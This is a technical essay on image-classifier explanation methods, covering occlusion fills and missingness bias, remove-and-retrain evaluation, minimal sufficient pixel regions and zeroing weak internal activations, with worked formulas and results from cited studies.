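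Blur has the opposite weakness, since it adds little but also removes little. Jain, Salman and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022).

Generated fills are meant to remove the content without leaving a visible hole. A second model, trained to produce images, fills the gap with something plausible, as in the recent *Inpainting Insights* (2026). The model will usually fill the gap left by a dog's head with another dog's head, a problem shared by Covert and colleagues' average over plausible fills. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) deals with this by steering the image generator, Stable Diffusion, towards the classifier's second-ranked class. If the classifier ranks "sheep" just below "dog", the generator fills the gap with something suitable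 for a sheep, and the experimenter checks whether the label changes to "sheep". This gives a clear comparison between two classes but no longer measures the effect of simply removing the head. It also requires a generator that can draw both classes. Stable Diffusion fails on some of ImageNet's finer distinctions, so the method first selects classes that it can draw.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues call errors caused by the fill itself *missingness bias*. To measure it, they tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing squares of 16 × 16 pixels in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For the ResNet, they painted the squares black. For the transformer, they deleted the squares' patch tokens after the network had recorded each token's position. The transformer needed no fill because attention can work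 with any number of tokens.

As more squares were removed, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble a grid of black squares more than the original photographs. The ResNet classified one picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing, while the transformer classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug".

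The ResNet also changed its answer quickly when the least salient squares were removed first, so the loss of important content is unlikely to be the main cause. With a quarter of the image removed, its new answers were largely unrelated to the old ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The transformer's changed answers mostly remained related to the original class.

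Jain and colleagues repeated the test with other convolutional networks, with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, and with irregular regions that followed the contours of the image. The bias appeared in every case, though it was weaker for very large patches. Filling the removed regions with average grey or random colours gave results close to those for black, while blurring them reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

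Deleting tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted the squares black for the transformer too, it did worse than with deleted tokens but still much better than the ResNet, so the architecture itself seems to make a difference. These experiments removed far more of the image than a classic occlusion test does, often a quarter or half of it in scattered pieces. A single grey square disturbs the image less, so the results are most worrying for methods that hide many areas at once.

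LIME, one such method, hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear formula that predicts the class logit based on which regions are visible. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked regions under two different colours agreed barely more than random selections would.

They then removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the label changed. For the ResNet, its own LIME maps did no better than random maps or maps made for a different network. Learned masks in the style of Fong and Vedaldi, with a black fill, were also indistinguishable from random. This may mean that the maps were poor, or that black squares changed the label so easily that the test couldn't separate good maps from bad ones. When they deleted tokens from the transformer's input instead, the transformer's own maps clearly performed best.

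### Giving strange pictures less weight

Instead of finding a better fill, an experimenter can accept that some masked pictures will look strange and trust the classifier less on those. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, gave each masked picture an *inlier score*, a number from 0 to 1 for how ordinary it looks, and multiplied the class probability by it. Let $h$ be the highest similarity between a picture's internal features and the weights of any class, as measured by a network trained for this purpose. The inlier score is

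$$s = \frac{h(\text{masked}) - h(\text{all grey})}{h(\text{original}) - h(\text{all grey})}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If $h$ is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for an all-grey picture and 0.5 for the masked one, then $s$ is 0.5, and a probability of 0.9 for "dog" counts as 0.45.

Qiu and colleagues applied this correction to sliding-patch occlusion, LIME and RISE, a method that averages the scores of many randomly masked pictures. They reported better results on computational measures and in tests with people. The correction also spares users from having to choose a sharp cut-off between ordinary and strange pictures. But the inlier score can't fully separate strangeness from lost evidence. Hiding a dog's head makes the picture less similar to every class because the head is gone, even if the fill looks natural, so the correction reduces part of the effect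 the experiment is meant to measure.

### Retraining after removal

A more radical solution is to train a network on masked pictures so that they are no longer unusual to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this to compare saliency methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, and called the procedure RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. They made a saliency map for every picture in the training and test sets and replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and measured their accuracy on the altered test pictures. Accuracy should fall sharply if a map had found the pixels that matter.

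Hooker and colleagues argued for retraining by replacing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures at random. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original pictures to 0.5% on the altered ones, but networks trained on altered pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on pictures like these.

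Hooker and colleagues showed this more clearly with a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 input numbers carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless numbers as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed them, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to test 18 variants of saliency methods on three photograph collections, training five networks for each setting. Their main result was that several popular methods did worse than random selection. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or the related guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, did far better than random.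 The 18 variants did not include occlusion maps, so the ranking doesn't extend to them.

The retrained network is not the one that produced the saliency maps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, so a correct map can get a poor result. Suppose the original classifier recognises dogs entirely by their heads, and a saliency map correctly marks the heads. After the heads are removed, a new network can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies, and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing increasing amounts of the image and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy once no substitute is left. This can reveal redundancy in the images, but it doesn't show which of the redundant parts the original network used.

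*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a saliency map can score well on ROAR without containing any information about the network. Its proof uses images with two pixels, where the label always equals the first pixel and the second is irrelevant to the label. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect ROAR score, because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label. The map would get the same score even if the network under study relied on the second pixel. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label a set of pixels carries in the dataset, which may differ from how much of that information a particular network uses.

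Song and colleagues found that the shape of the removed area causes this problem in practice. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks were right 71.0% of the time with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28.2% of the time with a random rectangle of the same area removed. Neither choice used any knowledge of the network. Blurring a saliency map can't add information about the network, but it makes the removed areas more compact, and it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also tend to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' advantage may come from the compactness of the areas they remove.

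The outline of the removed area can create an error in the other direction. If a map marks exactly the dog for removal, a retrained network can learn to identify the class from the dog-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces this leak by estimating the missing pixels from the surrounding ones and adding noise, which makes it harder to tell which pixels are original. With this fill, results with and without retraining agreed well enough that the paper's method, ROAD, omits retraining. Omitting it answers the objection about a different network, but not the one about compact areas. Blurring the maps improved their ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

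### Current removal methods

Many recent methods use vision transformers, where patch tokens can be deleted without putting anything in their place. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) delete each of a photograph's 196 patch tokens in turn and record the drop in the probability of the correct class. This is essentially Zeiler and Fergus's procedure with a 16-pixel patch and stride, except that the patch is deleted instead of covered with a grey square. They then divide the average drop for tokens outside a box drawn around the object by the average drop for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

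On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture could differ substantially in which parts of an image they relied on, depending on how they were trained. For some classes, several networks depended heavily on things outside the object, such as watermarks. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer retrained with half its tokens missing behaved much like the original, which supports deleting tokens to hide parts of an image. But each token covers a small area, so this method can easily miss larger regions whose parts substitute for one another.

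Transformers aren't immune to missingness bias when an experimenter does use a fill. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe one that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing $q_{\text{masked}}(c)$, the share of masked pictures that receive label $c$, with the share $q_{\text{clean}}(c)$ for untouched pictures:

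$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_c q_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{q_{\text{masked}}(c)}{q_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

If a classifier calls half of all clean scans healthy but 90% of masked ones, this measure is about 0.37. It would be zero if the shares stayed the same. Some of the shift may be legitimate, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the mask hides the tumour. But Sridhar and colleagues still found a shift when their masks avoided the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

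Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and passes its logits $z$ through a linear adjustment, $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the clean one, preferably with a separate adjustment for each level of masking. On medical data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole network did. The aim is questionable, however, because fitting favors the original prediction even when the mask has removed the real reason for it, so a genuine effect may shrink along with the bias.

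Salvage, which Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *SALVAGE*, introduced, takes the remaining option and trains the classifier on masked pictures before explaining it. A second network, the explainer, then learns to predict the classifier's output for any combination of visible and hidden patches. For each patch $i$ and each class, the explainer produces one number for when the patch is visible, $\phi_i^{+}$, and one for when it is hidden, $\phi_i^{-}$. If $S$ is the set of visible patches, the predicted probabilities are

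$$u(S) = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i^{+} + \sum_{i \notin S}\phi_i^{-}\right)$$

The patch's importance is the difference $\phi_i^{+} - \phi_i^{-}$, an estimate similar to the Shapley value. During training, half of the masks are biased towards showing the patches that currently seem most important and the other half towards hiding them, because random masks too often give the explainer pictures that are nearly all easy to recognise or nearly all impossible.

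Naouar and colleagues compared Salvage with ten other methods on four image collections. For their main measure, they hid the patches in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and took the difference in average class probability between the two runs. A random map scores 0, and higher scores are better. The table shows Salvage and four of the other methods. ViT-Shapley, the method most similar to Salvage, trains an explainer to estimate Shapley values directly.

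| Method | Pets | ImageNette (everyday objects) | Bone X-rays | White blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvage | 68.5 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Shapley | 61.1 | 40.3 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| RISE | 63.7 | 22.9 | 56.5 | 20.7 |
| Plain gradients | 51.1 | 27.7 | 25.3 | 42.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.6 | −1.9 | 16.2 | −18.5 |

Salvage had the best score on every collection. This comparison favours it somewhat, because the score is based on how the classifier responds when patches are hidden, which is what Salvage's explainer learned to predict. On the pet photographs, Naouar and colleagues also checked how many of the top-ranked patches fell within the region that people had marked. Here plain gradients scored 76.3 and Salvage 73.5. The two results are compatible, because the patches that most influence the classifier need not be the ones people marked.

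The explainer can also classify pictures on its own by adding up its numbers for all the patches. On the pet photographs it was right 93.3% of the time, against 95.9% for the original classifier. The sum shows how much each patch contributes, but the explainer uses the whole picture to calculate each number, so a patch's contribution may reflect its surroundings, unlike in a BagNet.

### What a drop, or no drop, supports

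When a grey square over the dog's head lowers the score, the result shows only the effect of that replacement on this classifier's score for this photograph. The square itself, rather than the loss of the head, may have caused the drop. The simplest check is to put the same square elsewhere. If it lowers the "dog" logit by 4 over the head and by 1.5 over an empty patch of lawn, most of the drop probably comes from losing the head. The check is imperfect because the square creates different edges on a face than on grass, so it helps to repeat the test with other fills or, in a transformer, with deleted tokens.

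When hiding part of an image changes the predicted label, the new label can help explain why. A change from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball" makes sense if there is a ball in the picture, but a change to "crossword puzzle" suggests that the classifier is responding to the mask. If the score for "pomeranian" rises, the hidden region may have supported another class, or the fill may have added evidence for "pomeranian".

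If the label stays the same after a region is hidden, the classifier did not need that region, given the rest of the photograph and provided that the fill removed the evidence there. Blurring a head or replacing it with a newly generated one may leave that evidence in place. Even when the head is completely removed, the body may be enough to produce the same label, which hiding both together can reveal. If a network is retrained with the region hidden and accuracy does not drop, this shows only that a new network could learn to identify the class from what remained.

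A large drop doesn't show that the hidden region is sufficient, which requires an experiment that hides everything else.

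## Experiments that keep only part of the image

The reverse experiment is to keep one region of the image, hide everything else and check whether the classifier still predicts the same class. Keeping only a dog's head may mean replacing 90% of the pixels, so the fill is more likely to affect the result than when it covers a single patch.

Dabkowski and Gal call the smallest region that is enough for a confident label the *smallest sufficient region*, and the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident label the *smallest destroying region*. Their seal photograph shows how much the results of the two designs can differ.

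Because of this difference, they looked for masks that do well at both tasks. Write $P_c$ for the probability of class $c$, $x_{\text{in}}$ for the picture with a fill everywhere outside the chosen region, and $x_{\text{out}}$ for the picture with a fill inside it. Their objective, which a good mask makes small, is in essence

$$\lambda_1 \cdot \text{roughness} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{area} + \log\frac{1}{P_c(x_{\text{in}})} + \lambda_3 \left[P_c(x_{\text{out}})\right]^{\lambda_4}$$

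The first two terms favour smooth, small masks. The third falls as the classifier gives the class a higher probability from the kept region alone, and the last falls as it gives the class a lower probability from the rest of the picture. They trained a second network on 250,000 images to produce the masks directly, so that they didn't have to solve the problem again for each photograph. This network processes more than a hundred pictures a second. During training they switched at random between a blurred fill and a noisy random colour, so that the network couldn't adapt to either.

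They also proposed a check that doesn't require filling in removed pixels. It cuts out the tightest rectangle around the region, enlarges it to the classifier's input size and calculates $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$, where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture and $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the class for the enlarged rectangle. Lower scores are better. A rectangle covering a quarter of the picture, with a probability of 0.9, scores −1.28, while the whole picture with the same probability scores 0.11. However, enlarging the rectangle may stretch the object, and the rectangle usually includes pixels outside the region.

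### Fixing the area in advance

An objective with several weighted terms has an arbitrary exchange rate, because nothing determines how much probability one hidden pixel is worth. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by fixing the area. For each share $a$ of the picture, they look for the mask that gives the highest class score $\Phi$ when everything outside it is blurred:

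$$m_a = \arg\max_{m:\,\lVert m\rVert_1 = a|\Omega|,\; m \in \mathcal{M}} \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. The experimenter then picks the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen level $\Phi_0$:

$$a^{*} = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a \otimes x) \ge \Phi_0\}$$

In most of their examples, $\Phi_0$ is the logit for the untouched photograph. They try six area sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image. For one picture, keeping only the best 15% gave a higher score than the whole photograph. Blurring about a fifth of the same picture lowered the score roughly as much as blurring all of it.

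Fong and colleagues point out that one such mask summarises a whole family of results, since no smaller mask reaches the same score. This is true only among smooth masks, and only if the optimiser found the best mask at each size. A search that can pick scattered pixels may reach the same score with far less of the image.

### The overinterpretation study

Carter and colleagues ran such a search. They define a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which $P_c(x_S) \ge \tau$, where $x_S$ is the picture with every other pixel masked and $\tau$ is a confidence threshold. Masked pixels take the dataset's average value. The search, called backward selection, works like this:

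1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, on its own, and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss reduced the probability least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, keeping a list of the order.
4. Put the pixels back in reverse order until the probability reaches $\tau$.

The result is sufficient by construction. It may not be the smallest possible set, because the search never reconsiders a pixel it has removed.

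For a picture with $p$ pixels, this takes about $p^2/2$ runs of the classifier. That is roughly 525,000 runs for a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photograph and about 4 billion for a 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore ranked the pixels by gradient and removed 100 at a time.

On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed on average 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels for 99% confidence, or about 22 to 26 pixels out of 1,024. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image for 90% confidence. The average varied by class, from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a photograph of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they were sky.

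Carter and colleagues also found that the ImageNet subsets clustered along the borders of the pictures, and concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their own control weakens this conclusion. When they ran the gradient-based search on CIFAR-10, it also chose pixels near the edges, whereas the original search on the same network had not. Both sets of pixels were sufficient, so the border pattern may partly reflect the search method.

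Four people then tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures with at least half the pixels masked. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people reach about 94% on whole pictures. The test was small and the participants had no practice with masked pictures, but the networks hadn't trained on them either and were right more than 92% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible.

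However, the networks had another advantage because the search had chosen those pixels to suit them. When Carter and colleagues showed the pixels selected for one ResNet18 to three other trained networks, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 25.8% and 29.2%, which was not much better than the human participants' accuracy. One of the three had the same architecture and differed only in its random starting weights.

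### Signal, flaw or odd input

Carter and colleagues tested whether the sparse pixels carry real information by training new networks on them. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 5% of the pixels visible for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | Inception v3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | Whole pictures | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 77.2 |
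| Whole pictures | Selected pixels | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 73.9 |
| Whole pictures | Random pixels | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.4 |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Carter and colleagues take the fourth row as proof that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the data. On this view, the networks have learned shortcuts that happen to work on the benchmark, and the problem is largely with the benchmark.

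Another possible explanation for that row is that the choice of pixels reveals the class, as a dog-shaped hole can. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe an explanation method in which one network selects a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit and a second network classifies the digit with 96% accuracy. The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit, so the networks must have learned a code in which the pixel's position stands for the class. Jethani and colleagues warn that a retrained network can learn such codes. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, a network given only the positions of the CIFAR-10 pixels that a gradient-based map had marked, without their colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% with full images.

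Backward selection chooses pixels that preserve the first network's prediction, so its choice of pixels could convey that prediction even though the method isn't trained to do so. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true label so that the selection wouldn't add information about the right answer when the network was wrong. But the predictions are right more than nine times in ten, so conveying them would be enough to explain the high accuracy.

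Carter and colleagues' results with mixed architectures also suggest that the selection of pixels passes on the selecting network's answers. A ResNet20 trained on whole pictures reached 92.5% accuracy, but one trained on the 5% of pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9%. A ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's selection reached 92.5%, below its usual 95.2%. Each new network was about as accurate as the one that had selected its pixels. Without such a leak, it is hard to see how a network could learn more from a twentieth of each picture than from all of it. Carter and colleagues concluded instead that the subsets contain no model-specific features. Training a network on only the positions of the selected pixels would show how much of the accuracy comes from a leak.

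When pixels are chosen at random, the choice can't reveal the image's class, and the last row agrees with Hooker and colleagues' finding that a sparse set of pixels holds a lot of information. On ImageNet, accuracy was 64.5% with a random tenth of the pixels, not far below the 71.4% with selected pixels. When the right class only had to be among the top five guesses, accuracy was slightly higher with random pixels (85.4% against 83.7%).

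These results don't explain why the original networks were so confident about pictures unlike any in their training. The networks may have a flaw and should have been unsure, or the search may have found unusual inputs that happen to produce high scores, as Fong and Vedaldi's early masks did. Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because the visible pixels are unmodified, but a CIFAR-10 picture can be masked in $2^{1024}$ ways, and a search through so many pictures can find unusual ones. The failure on random pixels shows that not every sparse picture gets the right label. The poor transfer between trained networks fits the second explanation well.

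The size of the subsets seems related to practical performance. They were smaller for pictures that a network misclassified, even though its confidence on those pictures was lower. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing made the subsets larger and raised a ResNet20's accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures from 69.4% to 75.5%. Averaging several networks also made the subsets larger.

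### SEAMS: preserving an output against a changing fill

A search can exploit a fixed fill more easily than one that keeps changing. SEAMS, a method that Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced, mixes three pictures at every step:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + M'' \odot x_{\text{dist}} + N \odot x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad M + M'' + N = 1$$

The mask $M$ keeps pixels of the original $x$. The rest is a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a "distractor", the same photograph after random rotation, swirling and recolouring. The optimiser then minimises

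$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\left[\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the probability of one class, $\mathcal{A}$ is a random crop, rotation or change of colour, and $\alpha$ is the budget that controls how much of the picture the mask may keep. With $\lambda = 2$ and an original probability of 0.9, a mask with a budget of 5% that gives 0.8 costs 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. One with a budget of 2% that gives 0.7 costs 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the optimiser prefers it. Unlike Fong and colleagues' masks, these masks also incur a penalty for raising the score above its original value.

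The sundae photograph shows the effect of changing $g$. A small vision transformer gave it a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Each mask was limited to about 1.5% of the picture. The mask for "ice cream" selected the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" selected the brown drizzle over the top. This is one photograph, but it shows that the method can separate the support for two classes instead of outlining whatever object stands out.

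To compare methods, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels and interpolated the rest from them. The average class probability for SEAMS was 74.2% on one transformer and 76.3% on another. The next best method, the gradient-based DAVE, reached 56.4% and 58.9%, and Fong and colleagues' area-limited masks reached 23.7% and 26.2%.

A further test on a smaller transformer provides a baseline for these scores. SEAMS reached 58.8%, but a random scatter of pixels reached 51.6%, because evenly spread pixels let the interpolation rebuild much of the picture. A solid box in the centre reached only 13.5%. Spread-out selections therefore score better on this test whether or not they contain important pixels, which may partly explain why the smooth, compact masks did badly. With 20% of the pixels kept, SEAMS led the random scatter more clearly, by 81.3% to 66.1%.

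SEAMS was also less impressive at finding pixels necessary for the classification. When Trędowicz and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels first, three of the nine other methods lowered the probability on the first transformer more than SEAMS did.

The result also depends on what fills the removed area. Across ten photographs, the classifier gave the kept regions an average class probability of 0.93 on a blurred background but 0.68 on plain grey. For a picture of a coucal (a bird), the probabilities were 1.00 and 0.26. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that their regions are sufficient only in combination with the background their method supplies.

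### Causal definitions of a minimal explanation

*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) starts from a theory of causation. It defines a pixel as a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels that can be hidden, in whole or in part, without changing the label, but hiding the pixel along with the whole set changes it. If the smallest such set has $k$ members, the pixel's *degree of responsibility* is $1/(k+1)$.

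The definition also applies to regions, including cases where either of two regions is enough to keep the label. In the invented "dog" and "sheep" example, hiding the head alone or the body alone leaves the label "dog", but hiding both changes it to "sheep". For the head, the smallest set is the body, so $k = 1$ and the head's responsibility is 1/2, as is the body's. The grass scores 0 because hiding it always favors "dog".

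In this framework, an *explanation* is a minimal region of the image that is sufficient for the original label when a background colour fills the rest. Finding one exactly is intractable, so Chockler and colleagues approximate it. They divide the image into four parts, calculate each part's responsibility, subdivide the parts that matter and repeat. They average the results over several random divisions, then add pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again.

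This kind of sufficiency concerns a single background. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) contrasts it with a stricter kind, in which the label must stay the same whatever values the other pixels take. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) calls a set that passes this stricter test a *sufficient reason*. The collar in the invented example is sufficient on a blank background but isn't a sufficient reason, because adding the grass changes the label to "sheep". For a photograph, the stricter test covers every possible picture that contains the kept pixels, which is too many to test one by one.

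Another way to strengthen the definition is to require necessity as well as sufficiency. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a minimal set that meets both conditions as a *complete* explanation. In the invented example, the head and body together form a complete explanation, but neither does alone. Kelly and Chockler add a version in which the kept pixels must also give the same confidence as the original image. Their algorithms need only the classifier's outputs and take about six seconds per image to find all these types of explanation for a ResNet-50.

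### Many sufficient regions, and which of them the network used

An image can have more than one minimal sufficient region. Suppose a classifier labels an image "strawberry" whenever at least two of the six berries in a basket are visible. Any pair is then a minimal sufficient region, and there are 15 pairs. If it needed three berries out of ten, there would be 120 such regions. In real scenes with several strawberries, apples or monitors, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few and drop the others, although any of them could have been part of a sufficient region.

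The region a search returns depends partly on the search itself. Five SEAMS runs on the same network, with different random seeds, gave similar but not identical masks. The area shared by two masks, divided by the total area they cover, averaged about 0.62. It was only 0.13 between a transformer and a convolutional network, which suggests that different regions suffice for the two networks. Carter and colleagues' algorithm can also find several separate subsets of one image. It masks each subset it finds and searches again, until the rest of the image no longer reaches the threshold.

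Even a region that every search returned might have played no part in the classification of the whole photograph. Suppose a late "dog" feature takes the larger of two signals, 6 from the head and 4 from the body, and the classifier answers "dog" when the feature exceeds 3. With only the body visible, the feature equals 4 and the label is "dog", so the body is sufficient. The feature equals 6 in the whole photograph, and removing the body would not change it. The experiment has found a backup that the network would use if the head were missing.

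Similarly, Carter and colleagues' finding that border pixels can suffice does not establish their conclusion that the network relies on them. Hiding only the border pixels would test that conclusion more directly. If this lowered the network's confidence more than hiding the same number of other pixels did, the border would have mattered in the full picture. If confidence stayed the same, the network might have ignored the border, or might have used it alongside other evidence that was enough by itself. Telling these two cases apart requires examining the network's activations on the intact photograph.

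## Experiments that remove weak features inside the network

A feature-removal test runs on the intact photograph, so there are no missing pixels to fill in. It can also show that a region is only a backup. In the earlier example of a "dog" feature that takes the larger of two signals, setting the body's weaker signal to zero does not change the feature, even though the body alone would be enough to produce the label.

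Deleting parts of a system to learn what they do is an old idea. DeepMind (2018) describes a study, inspired by decades of neuroscience research on brain damage, that deleted single neurons and groups of neurons from trained networks. A feature-removal test deletes the features that respond weakly to a given photograph.

### The procedure and its controls

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and record all the logits, including the margin between the top class and its closest rival.
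2. Choose a layer and record its activations.
3. Rank the activations by strength, and choose either a threshold or a number *k* to keep.
4. Set every activation below the threshold, or outside the top *k*, to zero.
5. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations and compare the new logits with the old ones.
6. Repeat with larger and larger removals, such as 50%, 90% and 99%.
7. As controls, remove the same number of activations at random, several times over, and then remove the strongest activations first.

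A fixed threshold removes more activations from a photograph that produces weak responses than from one that produces strong responses, while a top-*k* rule keeps the same number for every photograph. If units can output negative values, the experimenter has to decide whether "weak" means low in value or close to zero.

The percentage removed can also mislead. In a layer that replaces negative totals with zero, 60% of the activations may already be zero, so removing the weakest 60% would change nothing. The number of non-zero activations removed and their share of the layer's total activation are more informative.

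Random removal matters as a control because a label can survive surprisingly large losses. Let $c_k$ be the amount that feature $k$ in the last layer adds to the margin of "dog" over "cat", and ignore the biases, so that the margin $m$ is the sum of all the $c_k$. If each feature has an independent chance $r$ of staying, the margin that remains has

$$\text{mean} = r\,m, \qquad \text{variance} = r(1-r)\sum_k c_k^2$$

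Suppose 400 features each add 0.05 to the margin of "dog" over "cat" and 240 each subtract 0.05, for a total margin of 8. Keeping a random tenth of them leaves an average margin of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so "dog" still scores higher than "cat" in about 98% of draws. If the same margin instead comes from two features that add 4 each, "dog" scores higher in only 19% of draws, because both features are usually removed. The average loss of margin is 90% in both cases, so the label alone is a poor measure of how much margin was lost. And if keeping a random tenth of the features preserves the label, finding that the strongest tenth also preserves it is weak evidence that strength matters.

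Strongest-first removal is a control that tests whether the weaker features are sufficient to produce the label. If the main test kept the strongest 10% of a layer's features, the control removes those and keeps the other 90%. If the label stays the same in both tests, each set is sufficient on its own, so the strong set was not necessary.

### What takes the place of an activation

Experimenters usually replace a feature's activation with zero, but they can also use its average over many photographs or a value resampled from another photograph. In the last layer, replacing an activation $h$ with $v$ lowers the logit by $w(h - v)$, where $w$ is the feature's weight. The table shows invented examples with $w = 2$.

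| Activation in this photograph | Average over many photographs | Drop in logit with zero | Drop in logit with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

A test that replaces activations with zero counts the effect of a feature that responds equally to every photograph. Replacing activations with their averages leaves such a feature unchanged, so that test measures only how this photograph differs from a typical one. As the bottom row shows, replacing a below-average activation with the average also makes it stronger, so a test meant to remove thousands of weak features would strengthen many of them.

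Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, defend using zero as the replacement value in networks that replace negative totals with zero. In such networks a unit outputs zero when its pattern is missing from the picture, so zero represents absence better than a black pixel does. This argument is good for a single unit but weaker for thousands at once, because that combination of zeros may never have occurred in the network. It also doesn't apply to networks whose units regularly output negative values.

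Resampling avoids values that a feature never produces. If a feature has an activation of 5 in one photograph out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.05, which it may never output, while a resampled value is always 0 or 5. But resampling each feature from a different photograph separates values that normally occur together. Taking all the values from one photograph keeps them together but also brings in that photograph's content, so a picture of a sheep may add support for "sheep". Averaging the results over many such photographs, and reporting how much they vary, reduces this problem.

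### How much a classifier can lose

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the clearest numbers, although its purpose was to detect pictures unlike those a network was trained on. Its method, ASH, sets each picture's weakest activations to zero, then either leaves the others alone, scales them up or gives them all the same value. The cut-off is a percentile of the picture's own activations, so every picture loses the same share.

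On ImageNet, they applied the method to the 2,048 averaged channels that feed ResNet-50's final layer. Accuracy was 76.13% with the network intact, 76.01% without the weakest 65% of activations, and 74.98% without the weakest 90%. With the weakest 99% removed, which leaves about 20 features per picture, accuracy was still 64.98%.

These figures are averages over a whole dataset. A fall of about one percentage point could hide a larger number of changed labels, because some pictures may switch from wrong to right. The figures also don't show whether removing a random 90% would have done much more damage.

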